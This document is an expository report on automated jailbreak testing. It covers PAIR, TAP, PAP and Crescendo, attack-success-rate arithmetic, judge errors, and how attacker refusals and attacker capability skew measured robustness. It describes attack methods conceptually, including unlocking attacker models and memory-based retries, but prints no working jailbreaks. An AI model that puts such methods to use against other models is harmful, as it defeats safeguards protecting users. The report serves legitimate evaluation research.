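# How the choice of attacker model affects measured jailbreak robustness

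## How one language model is used to test another

Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get around its refusals. Developers measure it before they release a model, and researchers measure it to compare defences. The older method is manual red teaming, in which people try to break the model by hand. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) argues that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a deployed model will meet, and other language models have since taken over much of the work. One model, the attacker, writes messages meant to draw harmful output from another, the target. The target's score is the share of harmful goals on which the attacker succeeds, so it depends on both models.

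### Safety training and refusal

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers therefore add safety training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and an algorithm shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones. This often gives the model what Mazeika and colleagues call a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as part of this training for GPT-4, experts from various fields wrote prompts by hand to expose the model's failures.

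Many products also have filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, so a score for the model alone doesn't measure the robustness of the product. When Mehrotra and colleagues put a filter on GPT-4's replies, the success rate of one attack method fell from 60% to 39%, while the success rate of their own method fell only from 90% to 84%.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusal. *Tree of Attacks* uses a strict definition, under which a prompt jailbreaks a target for a given request only if the target then supplies what the request asked for. A cooperative answer to a different question does not count. This report covers black-box attacks, in which the attacker, like an ordinary customer, has access only to the model's inputs and outputs (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). White-box attacks use the target's internal weights.

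### Attacker, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The attacker receives standing instructions that describe its role and name a harmful goal, and it writes a message. The target replies. A judge, which is a third model or a simpler classifier, decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. If not, the software sends the message, the reply and the score back to the attacker, which writes another message. The loop runs until the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

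A harmless example shows how this works over several turns. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and the test goal is to obtain that ending. The attacker first asks for it outright. The target declines, and the judge records a failure. The attacker, which can see both the refusal and the verdict, next asks about the house where the story takes place. The target is allowed to discuss the house and describes it at length, but the judge records another failure because the description doesn't reveal the ending. The attacker then asks what happened to a character the target has just mentioned, and the target's answer reveals the culprit. The judge records a success, the loop stops, and the goal counts as achieved on the third attempt.

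If the attacker had refused its instructions at the second step because it did not want to spoil the book, or had drifted into asking about a different novel, the test would have recorded the goal as unbroken. The result would have been the same if the target had resisted a real attempt.

Four versions of the loop recur throughout the literature:

- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the method of Chao and colleagues. The attacker rewrites a single message again and again in the light of the target's replies. The target sees each version fresh, with no memory of the earlier ones.
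- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR. The attacker writes several variants at each step, and an evaluator model throws out those that have wandered off the goal before they reach the target.
- PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) comes from Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. A model rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques that the researchers collected from social science.
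- Crescendo, from Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, is a true conversation, closest to the example of the novel. It opens with an innocuous question and escalates by small steps that refer back to the target's own replies.

The methods are old by the field's standards but still in use. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) applied PAP, PAIR and TAP to two of Anthropic's Claude models.

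The judge often has two jobs. During the attack, its verdicts guide the attacker and determine when it stops, and afterwards they produce the published score. It helps to use a separate judge for each job. A poor judge in the attack loop can still misdirect the search, but it won't assign the final score. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran PAIR with a crude judge in the loop, a list of about 50 refusal phrases, and then rescored every attempt with a separate judge. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, also kept the scoring judge out of the attack.

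The harmful goals usually come from a published list. HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, has 510 goals, of which 400 are text only and 110 involve an image. Its categories include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. The simplest goals are the 200 "standard" behaviours, which are self-contained requests with no accompanying document. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the target clearly tried to carry out the goal, so a harmful program with a bug still counts. This rule is meant to measure the target's safeguards rather than its competence. Few studies run the whole list. Panfilov and colleagues report on the first 50 goals, and the early papers mostly used 50 requests selected from an older set, AdvBench.

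### From verdicts to a percentage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which the attacker gets a reply that the judge labels harmful. ASR@k is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Take ten goals with five attempts at each, fifty replies in all. The judge marks six replies as harmful: four on the first goal, one on the second and one on the third. Three goals out of ten have fallen, so ASR@5 is 30%. If only the first goal fell at the first attempt, ASR@1 is 10%. The share of harmful replies is 6 out of 50, or 12%. All three numbers describe the same afternoon's work, and papers have printed each kind under the name ASR. (HarmBench's own formula counts test messages, which comes to the same thing as counting goals only when there is an equal number of messages per goal and no pooling of attempts.)

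The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt on a goal has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for p = 1%, where the chance rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90. Ninety is the most queries that PAIR sends per goal in its main experiments. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker adjusts after failures or gets stuck repeating them, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

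The Crescendo paper shows the effect in real data. Over ten runs on each of 50 tasks, its attack on GPT-4 succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, but it succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks. The choice between these two measures can also reverse a ranking. In the same comparison, PAIR had a higher average success rate than many-shot jailbreaking, a method that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers (40% to 37%), but it succeeded at least once on fewer of the tasks (76% to 86%).

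### Why the figure is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that the target has a weakness, but if the attack fails, the target may still have one that this attacker, using this method, did not find before its attempts ran out. An automated ASR is therefore a lower bound on the target's vulnerability on the goals tested, and the true level may be much higher.

*Tree of Attacks* provides the cleanest demonstration because Mehrotra and colleagues held almost everything but the attack method constant. They gave PAIR and TAP the same attacker model, evaluator, 50 requests and target, GPT-4. PAIR succeeded on 60% of the requests and TAP on 90%, with fewer queries on average, a difference that can't be explained by a change in GPT-4's robustness. The results varied even more across attacks on a small Llama 2 chat model, made by Meta. PAIR succeeded on none of the requests, so a test using only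 PAIR would have given the model a perfect score. TAP succeeded on 4%, and GCG, a white-box attack that uses the model's own weights to search for effective strings of characters, succeeded on 54%.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that every model did badly against at least one attack, and that none of the attacks worked well on all the models.

Repeating a harmful request is sometimes enough to jailbreak a model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted a success. When they sent each one 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting, the judge that was a language model, Qwen3-30B, counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% figure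 deserves some caution, but the result still shows that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

Whether the measured success rate is a valid lower bound depends on the judge's errors. A judge that misses real jailbreaks lowers the rate, so the bound is still valid but looser. Chao and colleagues deliberately accepted such misses to limit false alarms, which can inflate the rate. On a sample of 100 labelled exchanges, the classifier they chose, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels more often (88%, compared with 76% for Llama Guard), but it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies.

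False alarms can instead push the measured success rate above the true one. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated the request into a less common language scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a judge that assessed the content of the answer. One reason was that 31 of 50 final replies from the model Vicuna just translated the request back into English. More attempts make the problem worse, since each extra reply is another chance for the judge to err in the attacker's favour.

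### Who played the attacker in the early studies

The first automated studies used very few attacker models. Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and used the smaller Vicuna-13B for their AdvBench results. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B throughout. Neither model was the most capable available at the time. Panfilov and colleagues explain that earlier work typically used models with minimal safety tuning because safety-trained models tend to refuse to take part in red teaming.

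The PAIR paper reports a small experiment comparing three attacker models against Vicuna-13B on 100 goals. The attack succeeded on 88% of the goals with Mixtral as attacker, 78% with Vicuna, and only 69% with GPT-3.5, which the paper lists as by far the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and offered two explanations. GPT-3.5 had safety training that the other two lacked, and the researchers could force an open model to begin its output in the required format, which they could not do with GPT-3.5. They did not test the explanations separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

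Other groups modified or replaced the attacker model to get around refusals. Zeng and colleagues found that safety-trained models often declined even to paraphrase a harmful request, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples until it did so reliably. They note that a model without guardrails might not need this training. *AutoBreach* (2024) set out to use GPT-4 Turbo as the attacker for every method, for consistency. PAIR and TAP then performed poorly because GPT-4 Turbo refused as soon as it was given the harmful goals, so the researchers went back to Vicuna-13B for those two methods.

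Russinovich and colleagues successfully used GPT-4 to run Crescendo, but they warn that an attacker's safety training can make it resist the task. For fairness, they also used GPT-4 for the rival methods that needed an attacker. This may have been unfair to PAIR, whose designers had chosen other models. If GPT-4 refused PAIR's instructions more often than Crescendo's, those refusals explain some of Crescendo's lead. The published success rates don't show whether this happened.

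Refusals still limit which models can serve as attackers. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long multi-turn attacks, reports that most instruction-tuned models refuse to write adversarial prompts even when told explicitly that the task is red teaming. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) still used Mixtral, alongside GPT-4, to write PAP attacks, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a newer open model, Qwen3-32B. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from every attacker they used, which let them show that attack success also rises with the attacker's general capability.

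An ASR of 10% can therefore have several explanations. The target may have resisted nine out of ten serious attacks. The attacker may have made only one serious attempt in ten, which succeeded, or it may have tried every time but lacked the skill to succeed more often. Readers of any such figure have to consider how much of it reflects the target and how much reflects the attacker.

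## Separating the attacker's failures from the target's resistance

An automated jailbreak test is meant to measure the target's resistance, but the attacker's own failures also lower the success rate. The attacker may openly refuse, or it may fail in its role by softening the goal or giving up early. These failures are a confound, meaning a factor other than the one under study that changes the result and can be mistaken for the effect under study. Skipped pills are a confound in a drug trial. They can make a working drug look ineffective, and if the patients in one group skip more pills than those in the other, the worse drug may look better.

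### The arithmetic of invalid attacks

Let v be the share of attempts that are valid attacks, meaning messages that really pursue the assigned goal. Let s be the chance that the target gives in to a valid attack. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker writes a valid attack and the target then fails, which has probability vs. If the attempts are independent, all k of them come to nothing with probability (1 − vs)^k, so

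ASR@k = 1 − (1 − vs)^k.

When v = 1, this formula reduces to the earlier one for repeated attempts. It treats every invalid attempt as a failure, which is nearly right, but a lax judge may sometimes count an answer to a softened request as a success.

Suppose a fifth of valid attacks succeed against a target (s = 0.2) and the attacker has ten attempts per goal. If every attempt is valid, the ASR is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If only 15% are valid (v = 0.15), the success rate per attempt, v × s, drops to 0.03 and the ASR to 26%, though the target hasn't changed. The attacker would need about 73 attempts per goal to get back to 89%. A v of 0.15 is realistic, since *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

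The table adds a second, sturdier target and a middling value of v.

| ASR over ten attempts | v = 1 | v = 0.3 | v = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A (s = 0.2) | 89% | 46% | 26% |
| Target B (s = 0.1) | 65% | 26% | 14% |

Now suppose the attacker refuses often against A (v = 0.3) and never against B (v = 1). A scores 46% and B scores 65%, so A looks safer, although a real attack is twice as likely to succeed against A. Because A's s is twice B's, the order flips whenever the attacker's v against A is less than half its v against B.

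The table shows an ASR of 26% once for each of the two targets because ASR depends only on the product of v and s.

### Level shifts and rank reversals

If v is the same against A and B, a low v reduces both scores but keeps their order, as each column of the table shows. This level shift invalidates any absolute claim about a target, but A and B can still be compared, though less reliably. The gap between them is 24 points at v = 1 and 12 points at v = 0.15. In a test with 50 goals, the first gap is about three standard errors and the second about one and a half, so at the lower v sampling noise could easily hide a real difference.

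Changing the attack method can also shift success rates while leaving the ranking of target models almost unchanged. *DARWIN* (2026) compares seven methods on HarmBench goals. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP succeeded on 1.7% of the goals and the paper's own method on 78.5%. Six of the seven methods ranked the four language models in the same order. Under the seventh, two models swapped places, and they were only one percentage point apart.

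Other changes to a test do reorder the targets. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on agentic tasks. When the attack moved from the data surface to the schema surface, 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order. Neither experiment varied the attacker's willingness, but together they show that a ranking that is stable under one change to the test may not be stable under another.

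Judge errors can distort comparisons between targets, just as attacker failures can. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each give in to half of all attacks, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more jailbreaks on the other. For a single attempt, an attacker with v = 0.7 has the same effect on the average measured success rate as a judge that misses 30% of jailbreaks and never raises a false alarm. The paper recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target, and the same argument supports reporting v separately for each target.

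In iterative attacks, the target's replies can affect v. A firm refusal that explains why the request is harmful may make a safety-trained attacker more likely to refuse too. Owiredu-Ashley suggests this may be why all three attacker refusals in the main ADVERSA experiment came in conversations with one target, but three refusals are far too few to establish it. If the effect is real, a target that explains its refusals will score better than an equally resistant one that declines in a few words. More resistant targets also keep the conversation going for longer, which gives the attacker more chances to drop its role. An attacker that writes all its messages in advance avoids the problem, but it cannot adapt to the target's replies.

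An attacker model probably refuses some goals more often than others, because safety training targets the most harmful requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. This evidence is indirect, since the requests came from defenders and nobody had told the models to play an attacker, but models that refuse such wording there may well refuse it in a red-teaming prompt.

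An attacker that refuses some topics can reverse a ranking even if it treats every target alike. Suppose half the goals concern weapons and half concern misinformation. Valid attacks succeed against target C 40% of the time on weapons and 5% on misinformation, while the rates for target D are 5% and 15%. With ten attempts per goal, a fully willing attacker succeeds on 70% of goals against C and 60% against D. If the attacker refuses every weapons goal, these figures fall to 20% for C and 40% for D. The test then misses C's worst weakness, and the average v doesn't reveal this because it is 0.5 for both targets.

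### Where independence fails

The formula is useful for seeing the direction and rough size of an error, but it's much less reliable for calculating the exact size, because real attempts aren't independent and goals vary in difficulty.

Invalid attempts tend to cluster. In the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues ran, the attacker's context included its own earlier messages, so an attacker that had refused once could see its refusal when it wrote the next message. Some refusals end the attempt, since, as *ATTCK-R* reports, a reply in the wrong format can halt the attack software. In the extreme case, the attacker either takes part in every attempt at a goal or refuses them all. With v = 0.15 and s = 0.2, the ASR over ten attempts is then 0.15 × 89%, or 13%, rather than the 26% the formula gives, and more attempts can't raise it above 15%.

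Successes also cluster on particular goals. Suppose 40% of valid attacks succeed on half of the goals and none succeed on the other half. The average s is still 0.2, but the ASR over ten attempts is 50% instead of 89%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of spread in jailbreak data covering 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over all prompts fell far more slowly, because a small fraction of prompts had extremely low success rates. Llama 3 8B was the exception, since every prompt eventually worked on it.

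In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for differences between goals by giving each goal its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). They assume independence only between attempts on the same goal. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

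Such crossings matter for v because an attacker that often refuses makes fewer valid attempts. One target might comply half the time on 30% of the goals and never on the rest, while another complies a tenth of the time on every goal. With ten valid attempts per goal, the attack success rates are 30% and 65%. With ten attempts per goal and v = 0.1 against both targets, the rates are 12% and 10%. When goals differ in difficulty, even a uniform refusal rate can therefore reverse the targets' ranking.

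Repeated attempts may also be copies of one another. If the attacker sends the same message each time and the target's settings leave no randomness in its replies, ten attempts provide no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of attempts and taking the median across goals. In its main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 after the researchers corrected the target's randomness setting.

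Finally, valid attacks are not equally good. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a GPT-4o target. Many attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded fairly often. The value of s is an average over this mixture. One attacker's messages might each work 20% of the time, while a fifth of another attacker's messages always work and the rest never do. With ten fresh messages per goal, both attackers reach a success rate of 89%. If the test picks one message and repeats it ten times, the first attacker still reaches 89%, but the second reaches only 20%.

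### Correcting for refusals does not correct for weakness

An evaluator who has counted the invalid attempts can use the formula to estimate s from the measured ASR. For example, an ASR of 46% over ten attempts implies that vs is about 0.06, and dividing by a v of 0.3 gives s = 0.2. This correction assumes that the missing attacks would have been as likely to succeed as the ones the attacker sent. If the attacker refused mainly on the most harmful goals, and the target is also most resistant on those goals, the corrected figure will be too high. Where the attacker refused every time, the correction can't be applied, and the target's resistance on those goals remains unknown.

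More fundamentally, s depends on the attacker as well as the target. An attacker could send the bare harmful request ten times in slightly different words. All ten messages would pursue the goal, so v would be 1, but most current models would decline them, so s would be close to zero. Even without safety training, the attackers Panfilov and colleagues used differed greatly in how often they succeeded.

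The attack method matters as much as the attacker model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 attacks on ten targets, all with the same judge and test software. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. TAP, which far outperformed PAIR in the early comparison on GPT-4, scored 0%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B looked stronger on average, at about 9%, and half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.1 only with TAP could not have learned from the number of valid attacks that other methods would succeed.

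### Two things robustness can mean

How much an attacker's weakness matters depends on the evaluator's aim. One aim is to measure worst-case robustness, or how well the target resists the strongest possible attacker. In the terms above, this means setting v to 1 and looking for the highest s any attacker can reach.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that an evaluator should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, adapts to it and has ample computing power, so that the result doesn't depend on "limitations of the attacker". They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded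 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on careful prompting, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Even a worst-case test gives only a lower bound on a target's vulnerability. Panfilov and colleagues tighten this bound by taking the highest ASR that any of their attackers achieved against each target, since one strong attacker is enough to break a system. Taking the maximum also reduces the effect of attacker refusals, as long as at least one capable attacker in the panel did not refuse.

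The other aim is to measure robustness to a specified adversary. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR has a clear meaning only relative to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. A test with a modest attacker is a legitimate measure of robustness to that attacker, but it is misleading to quote the result as if it covered every threat.

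Evaluators can specify the adversary in several ways. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) sorts its attacks by sophistication, from direct requests to a version of Crescendo that uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker and has a limit of 20 turns. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole domain of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues deliberately don't consider this cost, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. A company deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price may find the cost of breaking it more useful.

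A weak attacker is suitable for testing when the expected attackers are also weak, such as ordinary customers who try a few tricks they have seen online. These people can be more dangerous than their skill suggests. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) simulates an attacker who has many mediocre jailbreaks and few or no good ones, and learns from experience which to use. Across 15 targets, the average success rate was nearly the same regardless of how many good jailbreaks the attacker had, even when there were none.

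Weak attackers can also help distinguish between targets when strong ones succeed against nearly all of them. In the *DARWIN* results, the strongest method scored between 92.7% and 98.7% against three of the four language models, while TAP scored between 34.5% and 53.5% against the same three. If a weak attacker breaks a target, the result counts under both aims, since a stronger adversary could presumably do the same, but its failures only support a claim about weak adversaries.

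Even then, the attacker model should lack skill but still be willing to make harmful requests. A novice who wants harmful output will ask for it, so a model that refuses to ask is a poor stand-in, and v should be as close to 1 as in a worst-case test. The exception is an adversary whose only tool is a commercial chatbot with its safety training intact. That chatbot's refusals would hinder the real adversary too, so they belong in the threat model and in the score.

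## How measured success rises with the attacker's general capability

An attacker with v close to 1 can still have a small s if it lacks skill. The main evidence on what raises s comes from a study by Panfilov and colleagues (posted May 2025, expanded February 2026, published at ICLR). They found that models that score higher on a general exam are better attackers, and that attacks fail much more often once the target's score exceeds the attacker's.

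### 22 attackers against 29 targets

Comparing ordinary chat models would mix up willingness and skill, as the PAIR paper's result for GPT-3.5 may have done. Panfilov and colleagues therefore unlocked all 22 of their attackers, removing most of the models' trained refusals. This pushes v towards 1 for every attacker, so the remaining differences in success should mostly reflect skill. Unlocking can also change a model's exam score, so the relevant score is the unlocked version's.

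The study has 29 targets and covers more than 600 of the 638 possible attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, on the first 50 HarmBench goals. They had up to 25 attempts per goal, and a separate judge gave the final scores.

The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, on subjects including physics, law and psychology. A score of 0.62 means the model answered 62% of the questions correctly.

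### The capability gap

Subtracting one exam score from another would treat a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 as equal to a rise from 0.80 to 0.90, although the second halves the model's errors and the first removes only a sixth of them. Panfilov and colleagues instead convert each score to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the first rise is worth 0.41 and the second 0.81. The capability gap is then

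gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score).

It is positive when the attacker is the more capable model and negative when the target is. The researchers model attack success as a straight line in the gap, with the attack success rate also converted to a logit:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

The slope k describes how steeply success rises as the attacker improves, and b determines the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

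A target that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49. An attacker with the same score has a gap of zero, so logit(ASR) = −0.79, which gives an ASR of 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. An attacker that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.41 and a gap of about −0.90, so the formula gives logit(ASR) = −2.34, an ASR of about 9%. The measured ASR against the same target is therefore more than three times as high with the stronger attacker.

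The table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

| Attacker's score | Target at 0.40 | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.62 | 68% | 31% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 68% | 31% |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, because no attacker in the study scored above 0.62.

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of goals when given 25 attempts, so the target has the advantage under that limit. To succeed on half the goals against a target that scores 0.62, an attacker would need a score of about 0.72. The formula also implies that doubling the attacker's odds of a correct exam answer multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 2^1.73, or about 3.3.

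The typical slope gives a rough way to adjust a published ASR for the attacker that produced it. Suppose a developer reports an ASR of 5%, measured with an attacker that scores 0.40. Switching to an attacker that scores 0.62 adds about 1.55 to the logit of the ASR, which raises the ASR to about 20%. The adjustment uses only the measured rate and the typical slope, not the target's exam score. It assumes that the attack method, the number of attempts and the judge stay the same, and that the target's slope is close to the median. Sampling error also matters, because with 50 goals an ASR of 31% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a single measurement of 20% or 40% would still be consistent with the curve.

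### How closely success follows capability

Panfilov and colleagues give two figures for the correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success, above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because the study has only 22 attackers, despite having more than 600 pairs. With 22 attackers, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.93, and even this assumes that the attackers are independent data points, which models from the same family are not. The relationship is clearly strong, but its exact strength is uncertain. A correlation of 0.84 also leaves about 30% of the variation between attackers unexplained, so a more capable model will sometimes be the worse attacker.

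On the target side, they report an R² of 0.83, which means that capability accounts for 83% of the variation in attack success.

Attack success was more strongly linked to scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than to scores on its other subjects. This makes sense if jailbreaking is closer to persuasion than to problem solving, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in chemistry too, and 22 attackers aren't many for separating the effects of the two abilities. Answering multiple-choice questions about psychology also doesn't require a model to persuade anybody. The social-science score is still a sensible way to choose between two attackers with similar overall scores.

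The researchers also tested whether the judge inside the attack loop limited the attackers' success. A better judge raised ASR@1 but not ASR@25, probably because it helps the attacker reach or recognise its best message sooner, while over 25 attempts the attacker would have found that message anyway. An evaluator who reports single-attempt results should therefore keep the loop judge fixed when comparing attackers. Otherwise, the score of an attacker that serves as its own judge may partly reflect how well it judges. This matters less with many attempts, where spending on a stronger attacker should raise measured success more than spending on a stronger loop judge.

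### What the curve does not establish

Panfilov and colleagues compared models that already differed in capability, rather than making one attacker more capable and measuring the change. The models with the best exam scores also tend to be newer and larger, to follow long instructions better and to keep track of longer conversations, and any of these could be what makes them good attackers. MMLU-Pro is still a good predictor for an evaluator who just wants the attacker most likely to find weaknesses. But a developer can't use the curve to work out whether a particular kind of training will make a model more dangerous as an attacker, because that depends on what causes the higher success.

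The link between a target's capability and its robustness is harder to interpret. More capable targets may be more robust because they are better at recognizing disguised requests. But they are also mostly newer, and their developers have had more time and money to train them against attacks, and more published attacks to use. If that explains their robustness, exam scores would correlate with robustness even though capability doesn't contribute to it.

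Four early Llama models are outliers in the study, which suggests that safety training has a large effect of its own. Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since PAIR never succeeded there against the small Llama 2 chat model. The attacker, Vicuna-13B, is itself a fine-tuned Llama model and was hardly less capable than the target, so the curve would predict a success rate of perhaps a third. The comparison is loose, since the goals differed and nobody had unlocked Vicuna, but the gap between the predicted and actual rates is large.

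For any one target, the target's exam score is a constant that shifts the line sideways, so the slope k in the equation depends only on how success varies among attackers. Whether the capability gap matters, rather than the attacker's capability alone, depends on whether the lines for different targets coincide after that shift, and for the early Llama models they don't. The curve is therefore better suited to comparing attackers on the same target than to predicting an untested target's robustness from its exam score, and a developer can't claim that a model is hard to jailbreak because it does well on MMLU-Pro.

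Finally, the best attacker tested scored 0.62, and leading models in 2026 score far higher, so applying the formula to them means extrapolating. Exam scores also stop being informative near the top, where a few ambiguous questions can shift the logit considerably. A rise from 0.90 to 0.92 adds 0.25 to the gap, which by the formula multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.5. It would be surprising if two percentage points on a multiple-choice exam had that large an effect. When revising the paper, the researchers changed scaling "law" to scaling "curve", which suits the evidence better.

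### A small and a large attacker from one company

A more direct test is to run the same attack method with a smaller and a larger attacker model from one developer. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Mistral Small and Mistral Large, both released in February 2024. It used four multi-turn methods, Crescendo, GOAT, ActorAttack and its own R³. The targets were six older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3. Each goal got five runs of at most 20 queries to the target.

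The next table gives ASR@5 on HarmBench goals, averaged over the six targets from the paper's results.

| Method | Small attacker | Large attacker | Targets on which the large attacker did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 9% | 11% | 5 of 6 |
| GOAT | 7% | 10% | 4 of 6 |
| Crescendo | 8% | 4% | 0 of 6 |
| R³ | 25% | 29% | 4 of 6, with one tie |

Over the 24 pairings of method and target, the large attacker won 13, lost 10 and tied 1. It did better on the paper's other benchmark, the Crescendo paper's task set, with 17 wins, 5 losses and 2 ties. Judging by the percentages, that set seems to have only 15 tasks, so one task moves a result by almost seven percentage points.

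These results are compatible with a general advantage for more capable attackers, but a much less regular one than the curve suggests. Part of the irregularity is noise, since the HarmBench percentages imply about 90 goals per target and many of the differences are only two or three goals. The Crescendo results are harder to explain as noise, even though they aren't independent, because all six targets were tested on the same goals. The small attacker did better against every target and succeeded on nearly twice as many goals in total (about 42 to 22).

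The larger model may have done worse at Crescendo because it refused or softened its part more often. The attackers were standard Mistral releases rather than unlocked models, so v may have differed between them. The instructions may also have happened to suit the smaller model. Either way, the larger model would have been the wrong choice of attacker for an evaluator who ran only Crescendo.

The study addresses one weakness in the earlier evidence because its two attackers come from the same developer and were released in the same month. But Mistral has not disclosed the models' sizes, and "small" and "large" are only labels, so there is no measured capability gap to put into the formula. Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attacker family and used only one judge.

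The method made a bigger difference than the attacker model. The small model using R³ succeeded on 25% of the goals, while the large model averaged no more than 11% with any of the other three methods. R³ gives the attacker short notes on what it has tried and why each attempt failed, and removes the failed exchanges from the history that the target sees. With the large attacker, the full method reached an ASR@5 of 51.1%. This fell to 36.1% when the software still removed failed exchanges but kept no record of them for the attacker, and rose to 48.3% when the attacker received the judge's explanation of each failure. Novikova and colleagues conclude that the information available to an attacker matters more than its capacity.

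That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The comparison covers only two attackers, which may not differ much in capability, and the large one still did better with R³ in most pairings. The judge that scored the results also guided R³ during the attack, so R³ could have found responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Still, R³ led on some targets even with a fifth as many attempts. Against GPT-4o, a single run of R³ with the small attacker succeeded on 17.8% of the goals, while the best result for any other method over five runs was 15.6%.

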